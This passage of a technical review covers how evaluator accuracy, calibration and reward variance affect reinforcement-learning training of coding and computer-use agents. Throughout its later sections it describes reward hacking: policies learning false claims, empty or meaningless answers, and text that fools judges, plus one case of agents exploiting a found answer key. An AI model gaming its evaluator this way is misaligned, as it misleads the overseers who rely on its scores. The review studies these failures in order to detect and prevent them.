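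The amount of training data affected all three measures. Evaluators trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts sometimes got worse at selection as the number of candidates grew, because each additional candidate was another chance for a failed attempt to get the highest score. Selection improved with up to about 25,000 training attempts, but improved little between 25,000 and 100,000. Calibration error was 0.481 with 500 attempts, about seven times the error with 100,000.

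The source of the tasks also mattered. These results are for Flash. The last column gives the success rate after choosing the best-scored of 32 attempts.

| Source of training tasks | AUC | Calibration error | Success after selection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 0.814 | 0.076 | 61.2 |
| SWE-smith | 0.781 | 0.033 | 58.4 |
| SWE-Gym | 0.776 | 0.087 | 58.8 |
| SWE-rebench and SWE-smith | 0.807 | 0.138 | 59.6 |
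| All three | 0.807 | 0.067 | 61.2 |

The best-calibrated evaluator in this comparison was the worst at selection. Combining SWE-rebench with SWE-smith gave a larger calibration error than either source alone, which is hard to explain.

An evaluator's token limit must also be large enough to fit the attempts it scores. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, one evaluator could score only 12.5% of attempts, compared with 99.5% at 128,000. The success rate after selection was 67.4% at the lower limit and 73.0% at the higher one. A developer can check what share of attempts fit within the limit before looking at any other measure.

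### Combining the evaluator with unit tests

The final evaluator, SWE-RM, has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time, and learned from about 100,000 attempts. Shum and colleagues combined its score S with the result of the unit tests:

- r = 1 + S if the tests pass
- r = S if the agent finishes but the tests fail
- r = −0.5 + S if the agent doesn't finish

The score S lies between 0 and 1, so a failed attempt can never earn a higher reward than one that passes. S mainly ranks attempts with the same test result, but it can also put an unfinished attempt above a finished failure. For example, an unfinished attempt with a score of 0.9 earns a reward of 0.4, while a finished failure with a score of 0.2 earns 0.2.

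Like SeekJudge's graded reward, the combined reward lets the policy learn from groups in which every attempt fails. But the normalisation magnifies tiny differences in score. If four failed attempts score 0.02, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.05, the last gets an advantage of +1.63, even though the evaluator gives it only a 5% chance of being right. Shum and colleagues removed tasks that were too hard or too easy, which should make such groups less common.

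Each agent was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, trained with 16 attempts per task. The training algorithm, GSPO, computes advantages as GRPO does but applies the clipping rule to a whole attempt instead of each token. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent trained on the combined reward solved 54.8% of tasks, compared with 51.8% for the agent trained on tests alone. With SWE-RM as the only reward, the agent improved faster at first but did worse later. The table shows success rates (%) on other coding and command-line benchmarks.

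| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| "Poorly calibrated" evaluator | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The 3-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is 15 tasks out of 500, about one standard error if the two agents' results were independent. The gains of 1.5 to 2.5 points on each of the other four benchmarks make chance a less likely explanation, though they come from the same pair of trained agents. The damage from the third evaluator is far too large to be due to chance.

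Calibration has a clearer role in this combined reward, which adds the evaluator's score to the test result. If the scores all fell between 0.87 and 0.94, the test result would determine almost all of the differences in reward, while widely spread scores would have much more influence. GRPO's normalisation can't correct this because it rescales the sum rather than the evaluator's score alone.

For all of these AUC and calibration figures, an attempt counts as successful if it passes the benchmark's unit tests. An evaluator will therefore look worse than it is if it correctly rejects a bad fix that passes those tests.

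### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy can't be enough, even in principle. They define accuracy as the share of answer pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, a measure that is close to AUC and ignores how far apart the scores are.

The time needed to raise the average true reward by a fixed amount is provably at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance on the starting policy's answers. If V falls to a thousandth of its value, this minimum time becomes ten times as long. This is because when all likely answers earn nearly the same reward, small changes to the policy barely change its average reward, so the algorithm has little signal to follow.

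A perfectly accurate reward model can have a very small V. Razin and colleagues show that such a model can take arbitrarily long to improve the policy, while an almost completely inaccurate one can improve it quickly by giving a high reward to one good answer. The proof for the inaccurate model uses a simplified policy that stores a separate number for each possible answer. Both proofs assume exact updates rather than updates estimated from a sample of attempts.

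#### Why the best evaluator depends on the policy

Razin and colleagues also prove that which of two evaluators is better can depend on the policy being trained. In a version of their construction with invented numbers, a bug has two correct fixes, one in a function and one in the code that calls it. Policy P fixes the function in 20% of its attempts and the calling code in 0.01%. Policy Q does the reverse, so both succeed equally often. One evaluator rewards only the function fix, and the other only the calling-code fix.

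| | Evaluator for the function fix | Evaluator for the calling-code fix |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance with P | 0.16 | 0.0001 |
| Groups of eight with a reward, P | 83% | 0.08% |
| Reward variance with Q | 0.0001 | 0.16 |
| Groups of eight with a reward, Q | 0.08% | 83% |

The two evaluators would have identical error rates on a benchmark with equal numbers of attempts from P and Q, but each would be effective for training one policy and nearly useless for training the other. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can't fix this, because a group where all the rewards are 0 has no differences to magnify. Low variance is therefore less serious under GRPO when it comes from scores squeezed into a narrow range than when it comes from rewarding something the policy hardly ever does.

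#### Experiments with chat models

The experiments used chat models, not agents. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several different rewards. They used the scores of a larger reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward, in place of human preferences. They trained five reward models to imitate ArmoRM, each with a different share of Pythia's own answers in its training data. They also made a reward that ranked answers perfectly but gave them similar scores. All the rewards were put on the same scale, and the table shows some of them.

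| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers (%) | Accuracy on other answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Model trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Model trained only on other answers | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Perfect ranking, small differences | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

The perfect-ranking reward improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one imitation of the true reward worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the imitations stopped helping sooner than the true reward did, and the true reward sometimes fell because of reward hacking.

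After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy correlated negatively with it, at −0.28 on the policy's answers and −0.51 on other answers. A simple average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only six rewards, one of which the researchers had designed to be accurate and ineffective, so the negative correlations are weak evidence about ordinary reward models. The relationship can differ with other sets of models, according to the paper. RoboReward's correlation, for instance, was positive.

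A second experiment used four publicly available reward models and several starting policies. The best reward model depended on the starting policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it produced the largest increase in the model's own reward, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise to match.

Most of these runs used RLOO, which compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the scores' standard deviation. Squeezed scores therefore do more harm under RLOO than under GRPO. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for GRPO, which is more plausible for their conclusions about the mismatch between evaluator and policy than for those about squeezed scores.

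### Judging formats and the rewards they produce

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, kept the judge's model fixed and changed only how they asked for its verdict. The tasks were medical and scientific questions, again with no agents. The judge checked each answer against a list of weighted criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it judged the answer to meet. They trained two small policies, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, using GRPO with eight answers per question. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the results.

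Replacing true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 gave a better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the stronger of two judges, GPT-OSS-20B, ratings did better in 7 of 8 comparisons, by 1.1 points on average. Yet that judge's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four tests, measured against labels from three larger models. Ratings produced fewer ties between answers in every setting, so GRPO had more differences to learn from.

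This is only tentative support for Razin and colleagues, because the two accuracy figures are not quite the same measure. A rating one point away from the reference still counts as 90% right, while a true-or-false verdict gets no partial credit.

Other comparisons in the study show that ties can matter little. Each format change in the table increased the share of groups in which all eight answers earned the same reward, and all but one increased it greatly. Test scores are in percent. The medicine tests are HealthBench and RaR-Medicine, and the science tests are ResearchQA and RaR-Science.

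| Policy, judge and subject | Change in format | Groups with identical rewards | Scores on the two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-OSS-20B, medicine | No written explanation | 6.2% → 38.8% | 26.1 → 26.2 and 32.1 → 32.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B, science | All criteria in one call | 2.6% → 33.8% | 55.8 → 54.7 and 51.6 → 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B, science | All criteria in one call | 4.7% → 25.3% | 37.1 → 33.2 and 30.2 → 30.6 |
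| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B, medicine | Verdict before explanation | 7.3% → 12.6% | 14.0 → 15.3 and 26.6 → 27.5 |

In the first row, more than a third of the groups gave the policy no learning signal, yet its scores didn't fall. In the last row, ties became more common and the policy improved. Asking for the verdict before the explanation produced the best average policy in 12 of 16 settings and was the most accurate format in five of eight. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken explanation and then give a verdict that matches it.

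Checking all the criteria in one call lowered accuracy and increased ties, each in seven of eight settings, but the resulting policies were only slightly worse overall. The 7-billion-parameter policy trained this way did better on two tests and worse on two. A developer could therefore accept a measurably worse judge to save money, at least on tasks like these.

### Filtering data and reinforcement learning

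In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) asked whether one evaluator suits every kind of training for coding agents. Their agents wrote whole software projects from a description. The evaluator was another agent that inspected and ran the code before scoring it. The team compared the evaluator's scores with the results of each project's original unit tests on 104 tasks, with up to four attempts per task.

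*Best-of-N accuracy* is how often the evaluator picks the attempt with the highest test score. *Kendall's τ* is the share of pairs of attempts it ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly, so τ = 0.58 means it ranks about 79% of pairs correctly if there are no ties. The filtering measure is the average unit-test score of the attempts that the evaluator scored at least 8, which its instructions define as a pass.

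| Model used as evaluator | Best-of-N accuracy (%) | Kendall's τ | Average test score of kept attempts | Attempts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.4 | 0.579 | 0.615 | 139 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 67.3 | 0.553 | 0.595 | 129 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 62.6 | 0.493 | 0.610 | 133 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5 | 0.420 | 0.611 | 118 |

Qwen 3.7 Plus ranks attempts much better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, but DeepSeek's filtered set is slightly better. The Qwen Team argues that filtering and reinforcement learning need different strengths in an evaluator. A filter mainly has to keep bad attempts out, and can discard some good ones if there are plenty of candidates. For reinforcement learning, the evaluator has to rank attempts consistently and give them clearly different scores. An evaluator that gives every attempt a low score might be a safe filter, but it would leave the policy with almost nothing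 to learn from.

The argument makes sense, but the reversal in the table is weak evidence for it. Qwen 3.7 Plus has the better filtered set at the paper's other three thresholds (7, 9 and 10). If test scores within the filtered sets have a standard deviation of 0.3, the 0.016 difference at a threshold of 8 is less than half its standard error. The best-of-N accuracy of Qwen 3.7 Plus also varied by about 10 points between repeated runs.

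Fine-tuning Qwen 3.6 Turbo to copy the attempts the filter kept raised its success score from 11.41 to 23.52, compared with 21.61 after training on a random sample of the same size. But training on all 19,050 attempts, about twice as many, raised it to 24.75. That run's score fell from 23.14 to 21.15 between checkpoints before rising to 24.75, so the filter's 1.91-point advantage over the random sample could easily be noise. The team didn't train policies by reinforcement learning with the four evaluators in the table, so the other half of the argument remains untested.

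Another part of *The Verification Horizon* did use judges as rewards, for agents that build web pages. One kind of judge scored each page from its source code and screenshots, without using the page. Its ranking of eight models was close to the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.81 when the judge was Qwen3.7-Plus and 0.905 when it was Qwen3.6-Max. But when comparing two individual pages, Qwen3.7-Plus agreed with people about 41% of the time and Qwen3.6-Max about 35%. A judge can rank whole models well because its mistakes on single pages average out, but reinforcement learning depends on the scores of single pages. Policies trained with judges that only looked at pages learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. A judge that clicked through the pages gave better results.

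### What each test can predict

Only a few of these experiments trained a policy with each evaluator, and even fewer did so with agents. The table combines their results with the worked examples.

| Test | What a good result suggests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Selection among attempts | The evaluator can pick a finished attempt | Errors below the top score, as with evaluator B |
| AUC over pooled tasks | Successes usually outscore failures | Scores that reflect only how hard the task is |
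| AUC within each task | The reward favours success over failure for the same task | Rare mistakes that the policy can learn to repeat |
| Calibration error | Scores can serve as probabilities, thresholds or part of a combined reward | Whether attempts at the same task are in the right order |
| Reward variance and ties | The policy has differences to learn from | Whether those differences have anything to do with success |

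For a developer using GRPO, the most useful pair of tests is probably AUC within each task, which measures how often the evaluator scores a successful attempt above a failed one, and the share of groups whose rewards are identical and therefore give no training signal. Both tests should use attempts by the policy that the developer intends to train. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on other models' answers but low accuracy on the policy's own worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking.

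Even then, attempts collected before training can't reveal an evaluator's mistakes that the policy only later learns to exploit.

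## How a policy learns to exploit its evaluator

An evaluator's error rate depends on the trajectories it scores, and training keeps changing those trajectories. Suppose the evaluator wrongly accepts any failure with a certain feature, such as a false claim in the final answer. Eventually the policy makes that claim by chance, and the failed attempt earns a reward. GRPO then raises the probability of everything the policy wrote in that attempt, including the claim. The claim appears in more attempts, which also earn rewards, so the false positive rate rises even though the evaluator hasn't changed.

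Even one such accident can matter, because GRPO gives extra weight to a reward that is rare within its group.

### How 95% accuracy can fall to 10%

In an invented example, 20 of the starting policy's 100 trajectories succeed, 3 fail and contain a false claim, and 77 fail in other ways. The evaluator accepts 18 of the successes, all 3 failures with a false claim, and none of the other failures. It makes five mistakes, so its accuracy is 95%.

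A simple model of training multiplies the share of each kind of trajectory by e^(βr), where r is its average reward, and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. A larger β means stronger optimisation. The resulting policy is also exactly the best one under a KL penalty, where β is the inverse of the penalty's strength.

| β | Success | False claim | Other failure | Average reward | Evaluator accuracy |
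|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 3% | 77% | 0.21 | 95% |
| 2 | 55% | 10% | 35% | 0.60 | 84% |
| 5 | 78% | 19% | 3% | 0.89 | 73% |
| 10 | 71% | 29% | 0% | 0.93 | 64% |
| 20 | 47% | 53% | 0% | 0.95 | 43% |
| 40 | 11% | 89% | 0% | 0.99 | 10% |

The reward never falls. True success rises at first because most rewards go to real successes, then falls because a false claim always earns 1 while a success earns 0.9 on average. If the evaluator accepted every success, both would earn 1, the ratio of successes to false claims would stay at 20 to 3, and true success would level off at 87%.

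In this model, success is a single behaviour that is as easy to learn as the false claim. In practice, the false claim may be easier to learn because the same sentence can work on every task.

A developer who repeated the original accuracy test at β = 40 would still get 95%, because neither the evaluator nor the test trajectories have changed. A rarer feature might not appear in the test. If one attempt in 1,000 has the feature, a test of 500 attempts has a 61% chance of including no attempts with it. A training run of 54,000 attempts, like the main OpenWebRL run, would include about 54 attempts with it even if the policy never changed.

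### Which mistakes spread

Egashira and colleagues used their arithmetic tasks to study why only some triggers spread. They define a trigger's *conditional advantage* as the average advantage that a perfect evaluator would give to outputs containing it. If 20% of all outputs are correct but 30% of outputs with the trigger are correct, the conditional advantage is about (0.3 − 0.2)/0.4, or +0.25.

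The model was trained repeatedly, each time with a different three-token sequence as the trigger. When the trigger was common at the start, training collapsed if its conditional advantage was negative and mostly plateaued if it was positive. Rare triggers usually mattered less. Those with a negative conditional advantage died out, but those with a positive one could spread along with correct behaviour and still cause a plateau. It therefore makes sense for a developer to check whether the evaluator undeservedly rewards any of the starting policy's common habits.

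Chance also affects whether a policy exploits its evaluator. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li and colleagues in which 5 of 10 training runs with different random seeds collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. In another study, researchers planted eight biases in judges. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. One training run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator is safe.

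### Gold and proxy rewards

The best-known measurement of this problem comes from chat models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to track true quality throughout training, but human labels were too expensive, so they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and called its score the *gold reward*. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained the policy only on a smaller model's score, the *proxy reward*.

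They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, which is 0 when two models give identical probabilities and grows as they differ. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward from reinforcement learning follows:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the one in the example above. The slope is zero at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain peaks at β times d. If the curve continues to hold, the gain falls to zero once d reaches about 2.7 times its value at the peak.

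A larger reward model left α almost unchanged but lowered β, and even a small drop in β can raise the peak gold reward considerably. For example, with invented values of α = 0.45 and β = 0.15, gold reward peaks at d = 7.4 with a gain of 1.11. Lowering β to 0.125 moves the peak to d = 13.5 and raises the gain to 1.68.

Training the reward model on more data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but going over the same data four times didn't. A larger policy gained less from training than a smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

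Gao and colleagues also explain why simple random noise can't make the gold reward fall. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, then answers with a higher proxy score still have a higher gold reward on average, just by a smaller margin. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The arithmetic experiments showed the same difference between random and systematic errors.

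The gold reward was a model's score, so the study doesn't cover cases where that score differs from what people want. Gao and colleagues also warn that the curve may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

### What later work has confirmed and changed

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) confirmed that more data helps and measured how much, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain in gold reward grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, so each doubling of the data adds less than the last. This formula explained 95–99% of the variation, although log M alone fitted almost as well.

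The theory of Aouad and colleagues also suggests how far a policy should move from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. The useful divergence grows with log M, where M is the amount of data, so doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 more. But they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than selection does, so the 0.7 figure can't be used to configure an agent's training run.

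Later experiments don't always show the smooth rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found. Some policies plateau, and others collapse suddenly. A larger evaluator isn't always safer. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which simple tricks raised the average false positive rate of a 70-billion-parameter judge to 80.6%.

### A more accurate verifier that the policy exploited

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) gives the clearest evidence that training an evaluator for its task can backfire. It studies mathematics, where an evaluator (which the paper calls a *verifier*) compares the policy's answer with a known correct one.

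The rule-based verifiers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected about 14% of correct ones on average, for example because an angle was in degrees instead of radians. That share rose as the models writing the answers got stronger. So a rule's error rate can rise as the policy improves, even without exploitation.

To recover the lost answers, Huang and colleagues had a small language model recheck the answers that the rules rejected. They tried DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B both unmodified and fine-tuned on about 20,000 of its own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o. They also tried General-Verifier, a model of the same size that another group had trained for this task. Each combination of rules and model supplied the reward for training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The table shows the verifier models' accuracy on maths answers that the rules had rejected, followed by the policies'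 best-checkpoint scores (%) on three training sets.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall | DeepScaleR (maths) | Skywork-OR1 (maths) | WebInstruct (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | – | – | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules and untuned model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rules and fine-tuned model | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| Rules and General-Verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

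Fine-tuning the verifier improved its precision and recall, but training with it produced a worse policy. At regular intervals, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o, again given the correct answers, grade the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions. A separate check found that GPT-4o's grades agreed closely with those of two people. On DeepScaleR, the training reward jumped after about 450 steps, while the reward based on GPT-4o's grades didn't rise with it and later dropped steeply. The policy had learned to give almost empty answers or long meaningless ones, which the fine-tuned verifier accepted. The two rewards diverged in the same way at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and step 200 on WebInstruct.

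It is less clear that fine-tuning caused the weakness. The two verifiers also had different prompts, and only the fine-tuned one's included the original question. The untuned model was also easy to fool in a separate test with deliberately misleading answers. It accepted 23.6% of nearly empty answers and 20.8% of meaningless ones, while the fine-tuned model accepted 29.5% and 10.6%. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to find the untuned model's faults, but the policy that exploited the fine-tuned model started from the same weights. With one run per setting on each dataset, the difference could also be due to chance.

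A trained verifier can also do well. General-Verifier beat the rules on all three datasets. Another trained verifier, xVerify-3B, gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning. In the test with misleading answers, its false positive rate was at most 1.1% for each of the main patterns. Huang and colleagues trained a policy with it only on DeepScaleR, where the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's reward throughout. They recommend verifiers of this type because they produce no written reasoning that a misleading answer could influence. However, xVerify-3B is twice the size of the fine-tuned model and was trained on different data, so its format may not be the only reason for its results.

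### Evidence from agents

Gupta and Joshi's survey found no studies that tested evaluators by using them to train agents. The survey overlooks the experiments on OpenWebRL and SeekJudge, but few such studies compare an agent's reward with its true success over time.

The OpenWebRL run with an untuned judge showed the typical pattern of high reward and low success. Wan and colleagues tracked both measures in the SeekJudge experiments, and the formula for random errors helps interpret their figures. While an evaluator's error rates stay constant, the average reward can't rise by more points than true success, because J is at most 1. If reward rises by more than success, the error rates have changed, unless success fell mainly on tasks that the evaluator judges badly.

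On Qwen3-VL, CUAJudge's acceptance rate rose about six times as much as success under OSWorld's rules. The rules make mistakes too, but their J would have to be as low as about 0.17 for those mistakes to explain the gap. SeekJudge's acceptance rate rose only about 1.4 times as much as success under the rules, which a J of about 0.69 could explain. So CUAJudge's false positive rate almost certainly rose, while SeekJudge's may not have.

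Computer-use judges seem especially easy to exploit. *OSReward* (2026) tested many of them and found that they mostly err by accepting unfinished tasks, because they rely more on the agent's text than on what is on the screen. The policy writes that text, so it can learn to change the text without changing what it does on the computer. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes keeping judges reliable under sustained training as an open problem.

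### Detecting exploitation

The main warning sign of exploitation is a reward that keeps rising while independently measured success stays flat or falls. A constant gap between the two is less worrying, since it may only mean that the evaluator is lenient. To tell these cases apart, developers have to measure success on the current policy's attempts at several points in training.

The independent measure must also be hard to fool with the outputs that fool the training evaluator. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained with reasoning judges learned to produce outputs that also fooled the separate judge meant to represent true quality. A second language model is therefore a weaker check than a person or the final state of a database.

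Periodic human audits are practical if people mainly read accepted attempts. In the example with the false claim, the claim appears in 3% of the starting policy's attempts, so an auditor would need to read 99 random attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. It appears in 14% of accepted attempts, so 20 random accepted attempts give the same chance. The auditor still has to notice that the claim is false, and should also read some rejected attempts to estimate the success rate.

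An easier way to check for exploits is to include impossible tasks, because any success on them must be false. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that self-improving agents scored 100% in runs where they had found the answer key, compared with 35.3% to 88.9% in honest runs. One test case was accidentally impossible to pass without cheating, and the runs with the answer key passed it. This check catches only exploits that also work on the impossible task.

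Developers can also have another model check for exploitation directly. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) includes a prompt for a judge model that rates, from 0 to 10, how much a response targets the evaluation instead of the task. If that rating becomes part of the reward, the policy may learn to exploit it too.

### How well the defences work

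Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

Training a judge on adversarial examples can work well against known tricks. Li and colleagues searched for short strings that made a judge accept wrong answers, then trained the judge to reject them. In later policy training, this cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and eliminated all eight collapses seen with the original judge. But a new search found strings that still got 8.75% to 31% of wrong answers past the improved judges. The method makes exploits harder to discover, but it needs repeating as policies get better at finding new ones.

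Human audits are better at detecting exploitation than at correcting it. To estimate what correction would require, Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty evaluator with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect evaluator on every tenth step turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. With 256 attempts per step and 500 steps, these schedules require 12,800 and 64,000 correct labels, respectively. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the trigger while it learned to do the task properly.

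Early stopping is the easiest defence once a developer has an independent measure of success. In the example with the false claim, stopping near β = 5 would keep success at about 78%. A KL penalty can have a similar effect. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it made gold reward level off sooner but didn't improve gold reward at a given KL divergence.

Stopping early can't recover what the policy failed to learn from a bad evaluator. The scores in Huang and colleagues' table come from each run's best checkpoint, so they already include the benefit of stopping at the right time. On Skywork-OR1, the policy trained with the exploited verifier still scored 3.2 points below the one trained with rules alone.

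## When a small adapted evaluator beats a large general judge

Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier was more accurate than the untuned one, yet the policy trained with it was worse. Several teams that build web and computer-use agents have still trained their own evaluators, often small ones. They argue that a small model trained further on labelled trajectories from the domain can supervise a policy better than a much larger general judge, because it makes fewer errors on the policy's own trajectories. Only those errors affect what the policy learns. A general judge often misreads evidence particular to the domain, such as a small change on the screen that shows whether a setting was saved, and the further training reduces these errors.

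The claim about the policy's own trajectories follows from how training uses the reward to update the policy. The claims about domain evidence and labelled data concern accuracy, so a developer can test them on finished attempts. But even if these claims hold, the small evaluator beats the large judge only if its extra training removes enough errors to make up for its smaller size and doesn't add a new error that the policy can exploit.

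### Learning from a benchmark's own checks

In *WebRL*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents on WebArena-Lite, a set of web tasks with human-verified checks. In each round, GPT-4o also wrote new tasks based on the ones the agent had failed, and the team kept 500 of them. These had no checks, so the team adapted an 8-billion-parameter model to judge whether the agent had completed them.

The evaluator receives the instruction, the list of past actions and the HTML code of the final page. It gives a reward of 1 if it assigns a higher probability to YES than to NO. Its training labels came from existing checks. Qi and colleagues started with 1,186 training tasks, reworded them, changed details such as place and product names, and adjusted the checks to match. They then ran several agents on these tasks, which brought the training set to 12,200 labelled samples.

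They compared the evaluator with prompted GPT-4 models on the benchmark's test tasks and on 100 attempts labelled by hand.

| Evaluator | Accuracy against the checks (%) | Accuracy against people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted 8B model | 80.8 | 79.4 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, same inputs | 71.9 | 71.2 |
| GPT-4-Turbo with a captioning model | 72.6 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4V | 71.2 | 70.5 |

The adapted model had an advantage in the first column because it had learned to predict the same kind of check that supplied the test labels. The human labels remove that advantage and the gap hardly shrinks, but with only 100 attempts, a gap of 6 to 9 points could easily be due to chance. Accuracy is also a crude measure here, because if an agent succeeds 25% of the time, an evaluator that rejects everything is 75% accurate.

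Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 20.6% of the test tasks after copying demonstrations and 42.4% after reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-70B went from 23.0% to 49.1%, apparently with the same evaluator, so an evaluator can be much smaller than the policy it supervises. But the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the more accurate verdicts, because no run used GPT-4 as the evaluator and the ablations removed other parts of the method, such as the store of past attempts and the generation of new tasks.

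### Learning to read a whole attempt

In *SEAgent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) wanted agents to learn unfamiliar desktop software without human labels, and they trained agents with two different judges. One judge, built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, writes a short caption for every screenshot from an attempt, decides whether the attempt succeeded, and names the first wrong or redundant step.

The training data was small. Two agents attempted 43 Chrome tasks from OSWorld, and GPT-4o judged the attempts. Sun and colleagues kept only the 860 judgments that agreed with OSWorld's rules. They added 1,000 pairs of screenshots from before and after an action, each with GPT-4o's description of what had changed.

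Adding these descriptions raised the judge's precision by 2.5 to 4.3 points on three test sets. This supports the claim about small interface changes, but most of the judge's improvement came from elsewhere.

The table shows results on professional and office software, which the judge's training data didn't include. The success rate of accepted attempts is the judge's precision. If the judge is good, the success rate of rejected attempts should be much lower.

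| Judge | Screenshots | Success rate of accepted attempts (%) | Success rate of rejected attempts (%) | Estimated J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Last | 40.5 | 19.0 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | All | 70.4 | 14.7 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Last | 31.7 | 21.3 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | All | 25.6 | 23.4 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Last | 31.8 | 21.0 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | All | 23.5 | 24.0 | About 0 |
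| Adapted 7B judge | All | 69.3 | 18.0 | 0.28 |

The estimates of J assume that every judge scored the same attempts. The attempts that the untuned 7B judge accepted succeeded about as often as those it rejected, so about 24% of all attempts must have succeeded. That rate and the two percentages in each row determine J.

Both untuned Qwen models became almost useless when they were given all the screenshots. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a lack of training on long series of high-resolution images, which also come close to the models' input limit. Adaptation fixed the problem in a model a tenth the size of Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

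With the same inputs, the small adapted judge has a clearly lower J than GPT-4o. Their precision is nearly equal, but the adapted judge recognises only about a third of the successes, while GPT-4o recognises about half. The adapted judge does better only when GPT-4o is given just the last screenshot. Giving GPT-4o the rest of the screenshots doubled its J without any training.

#### The effect on the trained agent

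SEAgent turns the judge's verdict into labels for individual actions. If an attempt succeeds without redundant steps, every action counts as correct. If it fails, the actions before the first error count as correct and the erroneous action counts as wrong. The policy then proposes several actions for the same screen, and GRPO compares their rewards. Each action earns up to 1 point for matching the correct action's type and up to 1 more for being close to it, for example by clicking near the same place.

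Sun and colleagues trained the agent UI-TARS on VS Code, a program for writing software, with either the untuned 72B judge or the adapted 7B judge. The agent's success rate was 13.0% before training, and the table shows the rate (%) after training with each judge.

| Judge | Copying correct actions | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, untuned | 10.1 | 11.6 |
| Adapted 7B judge | 23.2 | 34.8 |

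In this direct comparison, a small adapted evaluator beat a general model ten times its size. The percentages fit 23 test tasks run three times each, which would mean 24 successes in 69 attempts with the small evaluator and 8 with the large one. That gap is about 3.4 standard errors if all the attempts are independent, but only about 1.9 if repeated runs of a task always end the same way. Neither figure includes the variation between training runs.

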